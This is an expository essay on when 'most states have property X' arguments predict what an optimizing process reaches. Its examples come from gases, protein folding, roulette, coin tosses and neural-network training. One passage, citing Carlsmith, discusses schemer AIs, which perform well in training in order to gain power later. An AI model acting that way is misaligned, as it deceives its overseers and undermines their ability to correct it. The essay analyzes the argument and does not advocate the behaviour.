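# State-space counting arguments: when they predict what an optimizing process reaches

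## What a counting argument says and what it leaves out

A counting argument is an inference from "most possible outcomes have property X" to "the actual outcome will probably have X". Such arguments appear in physics, biology and debates about whether advanced AI will be safe. A counting argument correctly predicts that a gas that starts in one half of a box will fill it, because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules are scattered through the whole box. The same reasoning fails for proteins, which fold in seconds or even milliseconds, according to the review *Protein Structure Prediction*. Nearly all the shapes that a protein chain can take are unfolded, so a counting argument would imply that it never folds.

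The two arguments have the same kind of premise and take the same step, so the difference between them must lie in something both leave out. Both leave out how the gas or the protein moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) points out that the classic count of the gas's arrangements would pick out the same "equilibrium" even if nothing in the box ever moved.

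The gap is easy to overlook because the conclusion often contains the words "at random". Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, describes a version that creationists commonly use against the theory of evolution. They count the possible states of something in biology, such as the amino acids in a protein, argue that only a vanishingly small fraction function at all, and conclude that it is basically impossible to find the working ones at random. If the count is right, this conclusion is correct for random draws, but evolution is not a random draw.

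### The basic terms

A simple model of the Amazon rainforest can introduce most of the vocabulary. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) describes the forest by one number, the fraction of the land that trees cover. The *state space* is the set of all possible configurations of a system, which here is the numbers from 0 to 1. (A gas needs six numbers for every molecule, three for its position and three for its momentum.) A *measure* is a rule that assigns a size to each set of states. A uniform measure sizes each set in proportion to its number of states or its volume, so covers between 0.2 and 0.3 make up a tenth of this space, as do covers between 0.8 and 0.9.

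The *dynamics* are the rule by which a system moves from one state to the next. In the Amazon, trees take up water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain. Above a critical level of tree cover, this feedback keeps the forest growing until it reaches a stable level. Below the critical level, the trees die off and the land becomes savanna. The *basin of attraction* of an outcome is the set of starting states from which the process ends in that outcome, so the critical level of tree cover separates the forest's basin from the savanna's.

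This model has two outcomes, so counting outcomes gives forest a probability of one half whether the climate is wet or dry. The sizes of the basins, however, change with the climate. If the threshold is a cover of 0.3, 70% of starting covers lead to forest. Menck and colleagues assume that the threshold rises as the climate dries. If it reaches 0.6 while the forest state still exists, only 40% of starting covers lead to forest.

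An *optimizing process* is a process that tends to raise or lower some quantity. A ball rolling downhill lowers its potential energy, natural selection tends to raise fitness, and training a neural network lowers its training loss, a measure of how badly it does on its training examples. The standard way to train a network is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss.

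*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) applies gradient descent to a much smaller problem, finding the square root of two. The program starts with a guess x and adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is two. At each step it computes the slope at x and moves x slightly downhill. From a first guess of 1, x climbs to about 1.41421. If someone changes x to, say, 3 halfway through, the next steps bring it back.

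Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, which is not quite right. A negative guess converges to minus the square root of two, where the quantity is also zero. A guess of exactly zero stays put because the slope there is zero, and a very large guess overshoots so far that the later guesses diverge. The basin of the positive root therefore has edges, and Flint says elsewhere in the same essay that every such basin has a finite extent. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction to a small set of target configurations, despite perturbations on the way. Counting states does not show whether a small target has a broad basin around it.

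### Enrichment

Let A be any set of states, for instance the good ones. Let u(A) be the fraction of all states that A contains, by the chosen measure. Let P(A) be the probability that the process ends in A. If each starting state leads to one definite end, then P(A) is the probability of starting somewhere in A's basin:

P(A) = ν(B(A))

Here B(A) is the basin and ν is the probability distribution of starting states. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) gives this formula for a single stable outcome and calls the result basin stability. For a set of several outcomes, B(A) is all of their basins together. If the process involves chance, the same starting state can lead to more than one outcome, and P(A) is the average, over starting states, of the chance of ending in A.

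Menck and colleagues estimate P(A) without mapping the basin. They draw T starting states at random, run the dynamics from each, and count the M runs that reach A. The estimate is M/T, with a standard error of the square root of P(1 − P)/T, which is below 0.023 for 500 runs. The method works well when P(A) is a sizeable fraction, but it fails when P(A) is one in a billion, because almost certainly none of the 500 runs would reach A.

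A counting argument also depends on the starting distribution. In *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping cascades*, Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020) simulated five parts of the climate system, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon, each of which can tip into another state. They used the share of runs that ended in a given combination of tipped and untipped parts as the volume of that combination's basin, and they note that this requires starting points that cover the space well and uniformly. Today's Earth is in one corner of that space, with none of the five parts tipped. Uniform starts are the right choice for measuring how well each end state withstands shocks of every size, but forecasting requires the starting distribution of the real process.

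The ratio of the two fractions is the *enrichment* of A:

E(A) = P(A) / u(A)

It is the factor by which the process makes A more likely than a blind draw from the state space would.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 states are good, and a process is equally likely to start in any state. If it is also equally likely to end in any state, it ends in a good state 1% of the time, so the enrichment of the good set is 1. If 700 of the 1,000 starting states lead to the 10 good ones, it ends in a good state 70% of the time, and the enrichment is 70. Enrichment can also fall below 1. A process that instead always starts in the same bad state and never moves has P(good) = 0, so the enrichment is 0. The count is 10 in 1,000 in all three cases.

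Since P(A) is E(A) times u(A), a count predicts the outcome when the enrichment is near 1. The conclusion that bad outcomes are nearly certain requires much less. It holds as long as the enrichment of the good set is far below its maximum possible value, 1/u(good). In the example, that maximum is 100, so an enrichment of 70 gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. If the same 10 good states were among a billion, the maximum would be 100 million, and an enrichment of 70 would give a chance of only 7 in 10 million. The enrichment would have to exceed a million to bring the chance of a bad outcome below 99%. So a critic who shows only that a process is not a blind draw has not yet answered the argument. The critic also has to compare the size of the bias with the size of the target.

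Very large enrichments are common, though. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures optimization in bits by dividing the number of states at least as good as the one reached by the size of the whole space, and taking the base-two logarithm of the inverse. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes two bits. Hitting the good set among the 1,000 states takes at least 6.6 bits. People have written plays as good as Shakespeare's, and Yudkowsky remarks that getting one by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries, which puts such a play well past 40 bits.

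Someone making a counting argument concludes from a tiny u(good) that the good outcome will not happen, whereas Yudkowsky uses the same fraction to measure how much optimization there must have been when it does. Rose, in *Protein folding*, similarly reads the protein estimate as showing that proteins do not fold by random search. A count is good evidence about the process once the result has been observed, but before then it is evidence about the result only for someone who already knows something about the process.

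*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) uses a difference instead of a ratio, defining "bias" as the probability that a search hits its target minus the target's share of the search space. The paper proves that a search with zero bias succeeds exactly as often as uniform random sampling, which is an enrichment of 1 in the terms used here. Its success probability is an average over every query in the search, while P(A) concerns only the end, but the same arithmetic applies. The paper also proves that bias sums to zero over all targets of a given size, so a search that favours some of these targets must disfavour others.

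Across all possible sets of 10 states out of 1,000, the average P(A) is 1%, whatever the process, so at most one such set in 70 can have an enrichment of 70 or more. This supports a counting argument when someone marks 10 states as good without regard to the dynamics, because the process is then unlikely to favour them that strongly. A critic can reply that people rarely choose targets and processes independently. Whoever wrote the square-root program chose the quantity to be lowered because its low points are square roots of two. Anyone claiming high enrichment therefore needs to show a link between what the process favours and what makes a state good, and often there is one.

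### Counting all states and counting acceptable end states

People who argue about counts often confuse the fraction of all states that are good with the fraction of *acceptable* end states that are good. The acceptable end states are those in which an optimizing process can end. A ball does not come to rest halfway down a smooth slope, for example, and engineers do not usually stop training a network that still gets most of its training examples wrong. Good states usually make up a much larger fraction of the acceptable end states than of all states.

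Suppose that the draining process can come to rest in only 50 of the 1,000 states. Of these, 10 are good and collect 700 starts, and 40 are bad and collect the other 300. The enrichment of 70 is then the product of two factors. Ruling out the 950 states where the process cannot stop contributes a factor of 20, because it raises the good states' share from 1% of all states to 20% of acceptable end states. Unequal basins contribute the remaining factor of 3.5, because 70% of the starts drain into that 20%. If the basins had all been the same size, the probability of a good outcome would have been 20%, the good states' share of acceptable end states, and a bad outcome would still have been more likely.

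With neural networks, both fractions become extremely small. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give the example of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign answers to questions. The network trained on 992 of the questions, and only about one assignment in 10^4,267 gets all 992 right. A count over all assignments would therefore predict that training fails even on its own examples. Training succeeds on them because gradient descent keeps changing the weights to reduce the errors on those examples.

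The count over acceptable end states is harder to dismiss. About 10^430,096,561 assignments fit the training data perfectly, and nearly all of them are wrong on almost all unseen sums. The share that gets even half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet trained networks generalize to unseen sums. Fitting the training data cannot explain this by itself, because all of these assignments fit the data equally well. Something else must make training reach the few that generalize more often than their share of the count would predict.

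Arguments about AI goals are often of this second kind. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers whether training will produce schemers, AI systems that perform well in training to gain power later for their own goals. The passage that Belrose and Pope quote from it compares only models that get high reward, so a good reply has to address which of those models training reaches. The objection that training is nothing like a random draw from all possible networks is correct, but it doesn't address that question.

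Five checks, in this order, separate the counts that predict an outcome from the ones that do not:

1. Which state space and which measure does the count use, and would another reasonable choice change the fraction?
2. Does the process spread over the whole space, or does it stay in one part of it?
3. Does anything bias the process towards some states along the way?
4. Are the acceptable end states equally likely, or do some have much larger basins than others?
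5. When someone draws states at random and keeps the acceptable ones, how many of them are good?

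## Choosing the space and the measure

A count needs a list of possibilities, and there is usually more than one way to list them. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) repeats John Maynard Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If the three countries are equally likely, the chance that he is from France is one third. But Ireland and Great Britain together make up the British Isles, so we could also list the possibilities as France and the British Isles. If those two are equally likely, the chance that he is from France is one half.

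Each answer applies the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one of them. A counting argument relies on this rule whenever it concludes that a process will probably reach a certain kind of state because most states are of that kind, without describing the process.

The finer list is not always the right one, as an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens, each black or white, and someone has seen 100 of them, all black. The finest list contains every way to colour the flock. If all colourings are equally likely, the chance that the other 900 ravens are black too is 1 in 2^900, or about 1 in 8 × 10^270. Seeing black ravens would never make the next one more likely to be black, so nobody could learn from experience. A coarser list records only how many of the 1,000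 ravens are black. If every number from 0 to 1,000 is initially equally likely, then after 100 black ravens the chance that the whole flock is black is 101/1,001, or about one in ten.

### Chords and cubes

With continuous quantities there is no finest list to fall back on. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If the circle has radius R, the side of the triangle is R√3. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(R² − d²), so it is longer than the side exactly when d is less than R/2. There are at least three ways to choose the chord:

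- By its endpoints. Put one end at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circumference with equal probability. The chord is longer than the side if the other end falls on the arc between the two opposite corners, which is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
- By its distance from the centre. Pick a radius, pick a point on it uniformly, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The distance is below R/2 half the time, so the probability is 1/2.
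- By its midpoint. Pick a point uniformly by area inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The points within R/2 of the centre fill a quarter of the circle, so the probability is 1/4.

None of the methods is defective. In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) excludes the diameters, which all share one midpoint, and points out that each method then uses two random numbers to select a single chord from the same set.

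A simpler case comes from van Fraassen, in *Indifference*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm depends on the measure. A uniform measure over edge lengths gives 1/2. An edge of at most 1 cm means a face of at most 1 cm², and faces go up to 4 cm², so a uniform measure over face areas gives 1/4. A uniform measure over volumes, which go up to 8 cm³, gives 1/8. A uniform measure over the nth power of the edge gives 1/2^n, so choosing n can produce any answer between 0 and 1. Only the first three powers are familiar properties of a cube, but even their answers differ by up to a factor of four.

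### Attempts to single out one measure

Van Fraassen rejects the principle of indifference. Most writers say that problems like Bertrand's are ill-posed because "random" does not specify which quantity is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen replies that this concedes his point, because the principle was supposed to supply that information and is redundant if the problem has to state it. Even an unambiguous principle would match the frequencies in nature only by luck.

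The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem had one answer after all. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he pictures someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The problem does not specify the circle's orientation, size or exact position, so Jaynes requires a solution that stays the same when any of these changes. If orientation does not matter, the density of chord midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the centre. If size does not matter either, this density must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q, which makes the probability of a long chord (1/2)^q. This rules out the endpoint method, whose density does not have this form. Finally, the same straws must give the same distribution on a slightly shifted circle, which requires q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

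Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction. Jaynes noted that the prediction holds when the tosser's aim is uncertain over a region much larger than the circle, and that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords.

Drory objects that the symmetries give a single answer only once someone has chosen a procedure. When the circle moves under a fixed straw, the chord's midpoint changes. In another procedure, the experimenter throws a dart and rotates a straw around the point where it lands until the chord is centred there. If the circle moves under a fixed dart, the midpoint stays the same but the chord changes. Requiring independence from position now gives q = 2, and the answer is 1/4. A third procedure, which uses a spinning needle to pick an endpoint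 and then a direction, gives 1/3. I find no reply to this in Jaynes's argument, and the experiment does not resolve the objection because it tested only the procedure that the calculation had assumed.

Symmetry requirements can also fail because there are too many to satisfy at once. For quantities that cannot be negative, requiring that the choice of unit make no difference leads to the log-uniform measure, which gives the interval from a to b a weight of log(b/a). This measure resolves the cube factory problem. If edges lie between 1 and 3 cm, the chance of an edge below 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 0.63, whether we calculate it from edge lengths or face areas. But van Fraassen shows that the measure fails for a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The chance that at least half is water is 0.27 if the log-uniform measure applies to the proportion of water, and 0.5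 if it applies to the ratio of wine to water. Norton quotes Jaynes's admission that the wine-and-water problem leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all the symmetries.

Another proposal, from Huemer's (2009) *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, is to apply indifference only to the variable that explains the others. Sue's 100-mile drive takes between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If all average speeds from 50 to 100 miles per hour are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Her speed explains how long the trip takes, so Huemer's answer is 2/3.

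The rule gives sensible results in cases like this, but applying it takes facts that a description of the problem often leaves out. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the cube factory. The answer would presumably depend on the machinery. The edge is basic if a saw is set to a certain length, and the volume is basic if a nozzle releases a certain amount of molten iron. Finding the right variable also doesn't make its values equally likely. Sue's speed explains her travel time, but if most of the road has a limit of 60, speeds near 100 will be rare.

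Norton draws a more radical conclusion, that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. In his version of the wine-and-water problem, we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. A uniform measure over this ratio gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine. The ratio of wine to water has the same range, and a uniform measure over it gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns one description into the other, so there can be no reason to prefer either measure. Norton concludes that a completely ignorant person should give the same degree of belief to every claim that could be either true or false. "France", "Ireland" and "France or Ireland" would all get the same value, which probabilities do not allow, because the probability of "France or Ireland" is the sum of the other two.

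On this view, a count made in complete ignorance cannot justify calling anything probable. This has a practical drawback, because assigning a single value to everything gives no odds to someone who has to decide whether to take a bet. But people are seldom completely ignorant of the process.

### Uniform measures that come from the dynamics

In *Problems for Probability*, Norton traces the clear probabilities of dice to their near-perfect cubic shape and the vigour with which people roll them. The *method of arbitrary functions* explains why the vigour matters. It shows that the dynamics lead to nearly the same probabilities for almost any smooth distribution of starting conditions (the "arbitrary function"). *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) traces the intuition to the philosopher Johannes von Kries and the first mathematical argument to Henri Poincaré,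 whose successors included Eberhard Hopf.

Poincaré's standard example is a roulette wheel with alternating red and black pockets. Suppose that there are 36 pockets, each 10 degrees wide, with no zero. The croupier's push determines the total angle through which the wheel turns, and that angle determines the colour. The argument then has three steps:

1. Mark every possible total angle red or black according to the colour it leads to. The result is a line of narrow stripes, each 10 degrees wide.
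2. Draw any smooth distribution of total angles over the stripes. If it is much wider than a stripe, its height hardly changes between one stripe and the next, so neighbouring red and black stripes have nearly the same probability.
3. Add up the stripes. Where the curve rises, each stripe gets slightly more than the one before it, and where the curve falls, slightly less, so the errors stay small in total.

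For a distribution with a single peak, the probability of red differs from 1/2 by at most the width of a stripe times the height of the peak. If the distribution is no more concentrated than an even spread over two full turns, its peak is at most 1/720 per degree. The difference is then at most 10/720, or 1.4 percentage points, for pockets ten degrees wide, and 0.14 points for pockets one degree wide. *Less is Different* (2011) gives the general result that the probability of red tends to 0.5 as the number of pockets grows, whatever the details of the spinning and slowing.

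The number 1/2 comes from the widths of the stripes. If every red pocket were twice as wide as every black one, the same argument would give red a probability of 2/3, even though there would still be two colours with the same number of pockets each.

Bertrand's difficulty also disappears here. We can describe the push by the wheel's starting speed or by its starting energy, which goes up with the square of the speed. A uniform distribution over speed differs from a uniform distribution over energy, but both are smooth, so both give red a probability close to 1/2 if the stripes are narrow enough. The cube factory has only one boundary, at 1 cm, so the probability there depends heavily on the shape of the distribution.

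Poincaré also proved that if a rotating object starts at angle Y and turns at speed X for a time t, the distribution of its final angle approaches the uniform one as t grows, for any joint density of X and Y. The final angle is tX + Y, less any whole turns. Small differences in speed add up, so two wheels whose speeds differ by 1% are ten turns apart by the time the slower one has made 1,000. The uniform measure over final angles therefore follows from the motion, without having to be assumed.

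Philosophers disagree about what these probabilities are. According to *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024), Michael Strevens and several others think the method gives objective probabilities a physical foundation, while de Canson doubts that the results are objective enough. Wayne Myrvold treats the starting distributions as beliefs that reasonable people might hold, which the dynamics turn into nearly the same forecast for everyone. On either view, the forecast requires some assumption about the starting distribution, but one much weaker than uniformity.

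### What coin tosses show

The coin toss is the standard example of two equally likely outcomes, and the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed it in 1986. In his model, a coin spins perfectly around a horizontal axis, and its upward speed and rate of spin determine the result. If the coin is in the air for half a second, adding one revolution per second to its spin adds half a turn and reverses the outcome, so heads and tails alternate in bands of spin rate one revolution per second wide. Longer flights make the bands narrower. *coin toss randomness* (2021) reports Keller's conclusion that at high launch speeds, the starting conditions that lead to heads and those that lead to tails form sets of equal size.

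Real coins also wobble. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out what follows, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) goes through their model. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the face that starts on top. During the flight the coin's angular momentum points in a fixed direction, and the arrow circles around that direction at a constant angle ψ. When the arrow has gone through an angle θ of its circle, its upward component is

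cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

The starting side is on top whenever this expression is positive. If the coin flips exactly end over end, ψ is 90 degrees and the expression reduces to cos θ, which is positive half the time. At any other angle, the term cos²ψ shifts the curve upward. At 60 degrees, the expression is 0.25 + 0.75 cos θ, which is positive for 60.8% of the cycle. Human tosses are much closer to end over end, and at 80 degrees the figure is 51%.

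A vigorous toss spreads the moment of the catch almost evenly around the cycle, as a vigorous push does for the stopping point of a roulette wheel. The method of arbitrary functions still applies, but because the stripes now have unequal widths, it predicts that the coin will land on its starting side about 51% of the time. Diaconis and colleagues based this estimate on measurements of real tosses, including 27 flips filmed with a high-speed camera.

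Testing such a small bias takes many tosses. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, had 48 people flip coins 350,757 times, catch them in the hand, and record how each coin started and landed. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. They came up heads 50.0% of the time.

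The two results are consistent. If p is the chance of landing on the starting side, and half the tosses start with heads up, the chance of heads is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for every p. Counting the faces therefore gives the right probability for someone who doesn't know which side started up, but is slightly off for someone who does. The enrichment of the starting side is 0.5077/0.5, or about 1.015.

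The bias also varied between tossers. Individual rates ran from 48.7% to 60.1%, though the most extreme ones came from people with relatively few flips, and leaving out the top four lowered the overall figure only to 50.6%. The bias shrank as people made more tosses. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that practice made the tosses less wobbly, but they cannot rule out tiredness or waning attention. The tossers also knew the hypothesis, so some of them could in principle have influenced the results, though the researchers consider this unlikely. Counting faces could not have predicted the differences between tossers, since every coin had two faces.

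### Agreement across measures

Often nobody can work out the stripes. A natural fallback is to try several reasonable measures and trust the count if they all agree. Daniel Bernoulli's argument about the planets, which van Fraassen recounts, passes this test. In the 1730s astronomers knew of six planets, all with orbits tilted by at most 7.5 degrees from the sun's equator. Bernoulli took every tilt from 0 to 90 degrees to be equally likely, so the chance for one planet was 1/12 and the chance for all six was (1/12)^6, or about 3 in 10 million. If we instead take every direction in space to be equally likely for an orbit's axis, the chance for one planet is 1 − cos 7.5°, or 0.0086, and the chance for all six is about 4 in 10 trillion. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly a million, but both make it hard to believe that the orbits lined up by accident.

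Replacing the uniform measure with one whose density is nowhere more than K times as high can increase a set's measure by at most a factor of K. With K = 1,000, for example, a set that fills a billionth of the space has a measure of at most a millionth. The distribution of a process's endpoints is itself a measure, so a limit on K also limits enrichment.

With many variables, however, K can be enormous even when each variable changes only a little. If each of 1,000 ravens has an independent 50% chance of being black, the chance that all are black is about 1 in 10^301. If each raven's chance is instead 99%, which is less than double, the chance that all are black is about 4 in 100,000. It is therefore much easier to get measures to agree about a handful of planets than about something with thousands of parts. The measures that people try may also agree only because they resemble each other.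 For neural networks, for instance, counting functions can give very different results from counting weight settings.

Huemer's rule suggests that a reasonable measure should describe the variables that the process sets. The roulette wheel suggests that it should also be smooth on the scale at which outcomes alternate, since a distribution with a spike on every red stripe would make red certain. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) notes that the philosopher Jacob Rosenthal calls such distributions "eccentric", and that the starting density in the method of arbitrary functions has to be justified by facts that are not themselves about probability. One such fact is that a croupier's arm cannot control the push finely enough to hit only the red stripes, which someone could check by measuring pushes. This is a better reason to exclude the spikes than the fact that they give the wrong answer, which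 would make the argument circular.

An optimizing process can meet both requirements and still end up far from a uniform distribution. In Flint's square-root program, every smooth distribution of moderate positive guesses leads to the positive square root of two. The result depends even less on the starting distribution than it does in roulette, but the dynamics gather the guesses at one point instead of spreading them out. If some guesses are negative, the probability of reaching the positive root depends heavily on the starting distribution, because each root has one wide basin instead of many narrow stripes. Counting end states works only if the dynamics spread the starting conditions over the space.

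## Checking whether the process spreads over the space: gases and typicality

Counting works best for a gas. If a box holds 100 particles and we record only whether each one is in the left or right half, there are 2^100 arrangements, about 1.3 × 10^30. Since the halves have equal volumes, a uniform measure gives every arrangement the same size. Only one arrangement has every particle on the left, a fraction of 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. The number with k particles on the left is 100!/(k!(100 − k)!). Summing over k from 40 to 60 shows that 96.5% of all arrangements have between 40 and 60 particles on the left.

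Real gases have far more particles. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, uses 10^20, roughly the number of molecules in four cubic centimetres of air. The share of particles on the left is then within a billionth of one half in all but 6 in 10^89 arrangements. Only one arrangement in 2^(10^20) has every particle on the left, and 2^(10^20) has 30 billion billion digits.

These fractions also give waiting times, if the gas keeps moving through fresh arrangements. If it took a new random arrangement a thousand times a second, 10 particles would all be on the left about once a second. For 100 particles, the wait would be about 4 × 10^19 years, or about 3 billion times the age of the universe. In the 1890s, Ernst Zermelo objected to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann that almost every state of an isolated gas must eventually recur, so entropy cannot increase forever. Boltzmann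 replied that Zermelo had not calculated how long this would take.

Boltzmann had introduced the count in 1877. In the modern vocabulary, a *microstate* gives the exact position and momentum of every particle, and a *macrostate* is a set of microstates that look alike on a large scale. The entropy of a macrostate is

S = k log |Γ|

where |Γ| is its volume and k is a constant. Opening the right half of the box to N particles that were confined to the left multiplies the available volume by 2^N, which raises the entropy by Nk log 2. *Equilibrium* is the macrostate in which the gas has spread evenly through the box, and it fills nearly all of the space.

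Evenly split arrangements are the majority only if "evenly" allows some leeway. With 100 particles, an exact 50–50 split accounts for 8% of arrangements, while splits of 49–51 and 51–49 together account for 16%. With 10^20 particles, the exact split accounts for about 8 in 10^11. *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics* (Frigg, 2009) describes the same difficulty in other models and solves it by grouping equilibrium with the states close to it. The combinatorial proof that equilibrium is the largest macrostate also assumes that the particles do not interact, which is nearly true of dilute gases but not of stars that attract one another.

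### Why physicists measure by volume

The volume measure has a justification that the measures for Bertrand's chords lacked. *Liouville's theorem* states that the motion of an isolated mechanical system preserves volume in its state space. If R is any region of states, φ_t(R) is the set of states that R turns into after a time t, and μ is volume, then

μ(φ_t(R)) = μ(R)

A short calculation shows why. If H is the energy, each position q changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum p at the rate −∂H/∂q. To find how fast a small cloud of states grows, per unit of volume, we differentiate each coordinate's rate of change with respect to that coordinate and add the results. Each position and its momentum together contribute ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, which is zero. For example, in a group of freely moving particles, the faster ones pull ahead, so a rectangle of positions and momenta leans over into a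 parallelogram with the same area.

Since the energy of an isolated system is constant, physicists apply the corresponding measure to the states with a given energy. If the starting distribution is uniform over these states, it stays uniform, so the probability of finding the system in any set A always equals u(A), and every set has an enrichment of exactly 1. The theorem also implies that a broad set of microstates cannot evolve into a smaller one. A ball can settle at the bottom of a bowl only because friction passes its energy to the surrounding molecules, which then spread over more states.

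Gradient descent does not preserve volume. With small steps it closely follows the equation dw/dt = −∇L(w), where w stands for the weights of the network and L for its loss. The same calculation now gives a growth rate of

−(∂²L/∂w₁² + ∂²L/∂w₂² + …)

The terms in brackets are the curvatures of the loss along each weight. A cloud of weight settings therefore shrinks in volume where their sum is positive and grows where it is negative.

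Flint's square-root program brings nearby guesses together in some regions and moves them apart in others. The curvature of (x² − 2)² is 12x² − 8, which equals 16 at the square root of two. With a step size of 0.01, each step there multiplies the gap between two nearby guesses by 0.84, so 100 steps shrink it by a factor of 37 million. Near zero the curvature is about −8, and guesses move apart on their way to the two roots.

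A uniform distribution over weights therefore does not stay uniform during training. Counting weight settings by volume might still predict well, but the physicist's reason for using volume does not apply here. Using volume needs some other justification, such as evidence that trained networks resemble random draws.

Even in physics, the choice of measure needs an argument. Goldstein asks for a measure that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon, and that does not change with time. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, also requires the measure to be invariant, arguing that states cannot become more or less numerous as the system evolves.

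One of Werndl's examples is the logistic map, a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The uniform measure is not invariant under this rule. If x starts out uniformly distributed, 32% of the values are above 0.9 after one step, up from 10%. The invariant measure has density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))) and assigns 20% to the values above 0.9. The uniform measure is invariant under the tent map, another rule on the same interval. Knowing the state space is therefore not enough to choose the measure.

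Invariance is not enough either, because if nothing ever moves, every measure is invariant. Werndl adds the premise that people cannot prepare systems precisely enough to produce a distribution in which slightly shifting a region would make its probability jump. This resembles the reason for ignoring spiky distributions in roulette. Werndl also requires that a set of exceptions has size zero exactly when it has probability zero under every preparation of interest. The standard measure meets these conditions, and any other measure that meets them agrees with it about which sets are typical. A further theorem covers sets of exceptions that are very small but do not have size zero.

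*Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium* (Frigg, 2010) raises a harder case. Volume is the only measure that every mechanical system preserves, but a particular system may preserve others too, and some of them could give a large size to a set with a tiny volume. This can happen even if the measures agree about which sets have size zero. Werndl's additional conditions are meant to rule it out. They rest on facts about laboratories, where someone prepares many gases, so they are harder to apply to the universe, which has started only once.

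### Does the count explain why gases spread?

Liouville's theorem does not show that a gas will spread. If all N molecules start in the left half of the container, the starting distribution is 2^N times as dense as the uniform distribution over the states where they are all on the left. The count can describe this gas only if the motion carries it out of those states and into the rest of the space.

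The *typicality account* tries to explain why a gas reaches equilibrium using as little information about its motion as possible. A property is *typical* if all but a very small fraction of states, by a stated measure, have it. The account began with the physicist Joel Lebowitz, and *Reconceptualising equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics and characterising its existence* (2015) describes it as the most influential one in physics. Goldstein argues that since equilibrium fills almost the whole space, a gas will reach it reasonably quickly and stay there for a very long time, unless the dynamics are "ridiculously special" or the gas starts in an extremely unusual state.

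An older explanation relied on *ergodicity*. A system is ergodic if, from almost every starting state, the share of time it spends in each region in the long run equals that region's share of the volume. Goldstein thinks this explanation is misguided. Nearly all states with a given energy look the same on a large scale, so averaging over them gives the values that physicists observe, whether or not the system is ergodic. Also, a gas of 10^20 molecules would need on the order of 10^(10^20) seconds to pass through its whole state space, yet it fills a box almost at once.

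The point about timescales seems right to me, within limits, and a simpler gas shows why. Suppose the particles pass through each other and bounce only off the walls. Each one keeps its speed forever, so the gas is not ergodic. It still fills the box, because small differences in speed add up, as they do for Poincaré's rotating objects in the method of arbitrary functions. But the speeds never settle into the distribution that collisions would produce, so counting states correctly predicts the positions but not the speeds. Frigg quotes the physicist Jean Bricmont, who similarly suggests that the mixing that matters may happen in a smaller space defined by the large-scale variables, though he says he does not know how to formulate this precisely.

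Frigg agrees that equilibrium states are typical in a gas. He finds three different arguments in the writings of Lebowitz, Goldstein and Nino Zanghì. The boldest is that a gas approaches equilibrium simply because nearly all its states are equilibrium states. Frigg replies that a system does not move toward states just because they are typical. For example, oscillators with no forces between them never even out their energy, however rare the uneven states are. In another example, which Frigg takes from Jos Uffink, the states along a single trajectory have zero volume, so nearly all states lie off it, but a system on the trajectory never leaves it.

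Another argument is that, because the equilibrium macrostate is so much larger than the rest of the space, only a vanishing fraction of the microstates in any macrostate are heading for lower entropy. According to Frigg, this does not follow, because the sizes of two regions do not determine which points move from one to the other. The conclusion is true in the Kac ring, a model in which black and white balls move around a circle and change colour at marked places, but it seems to be false in the baker's gas, another simple model.

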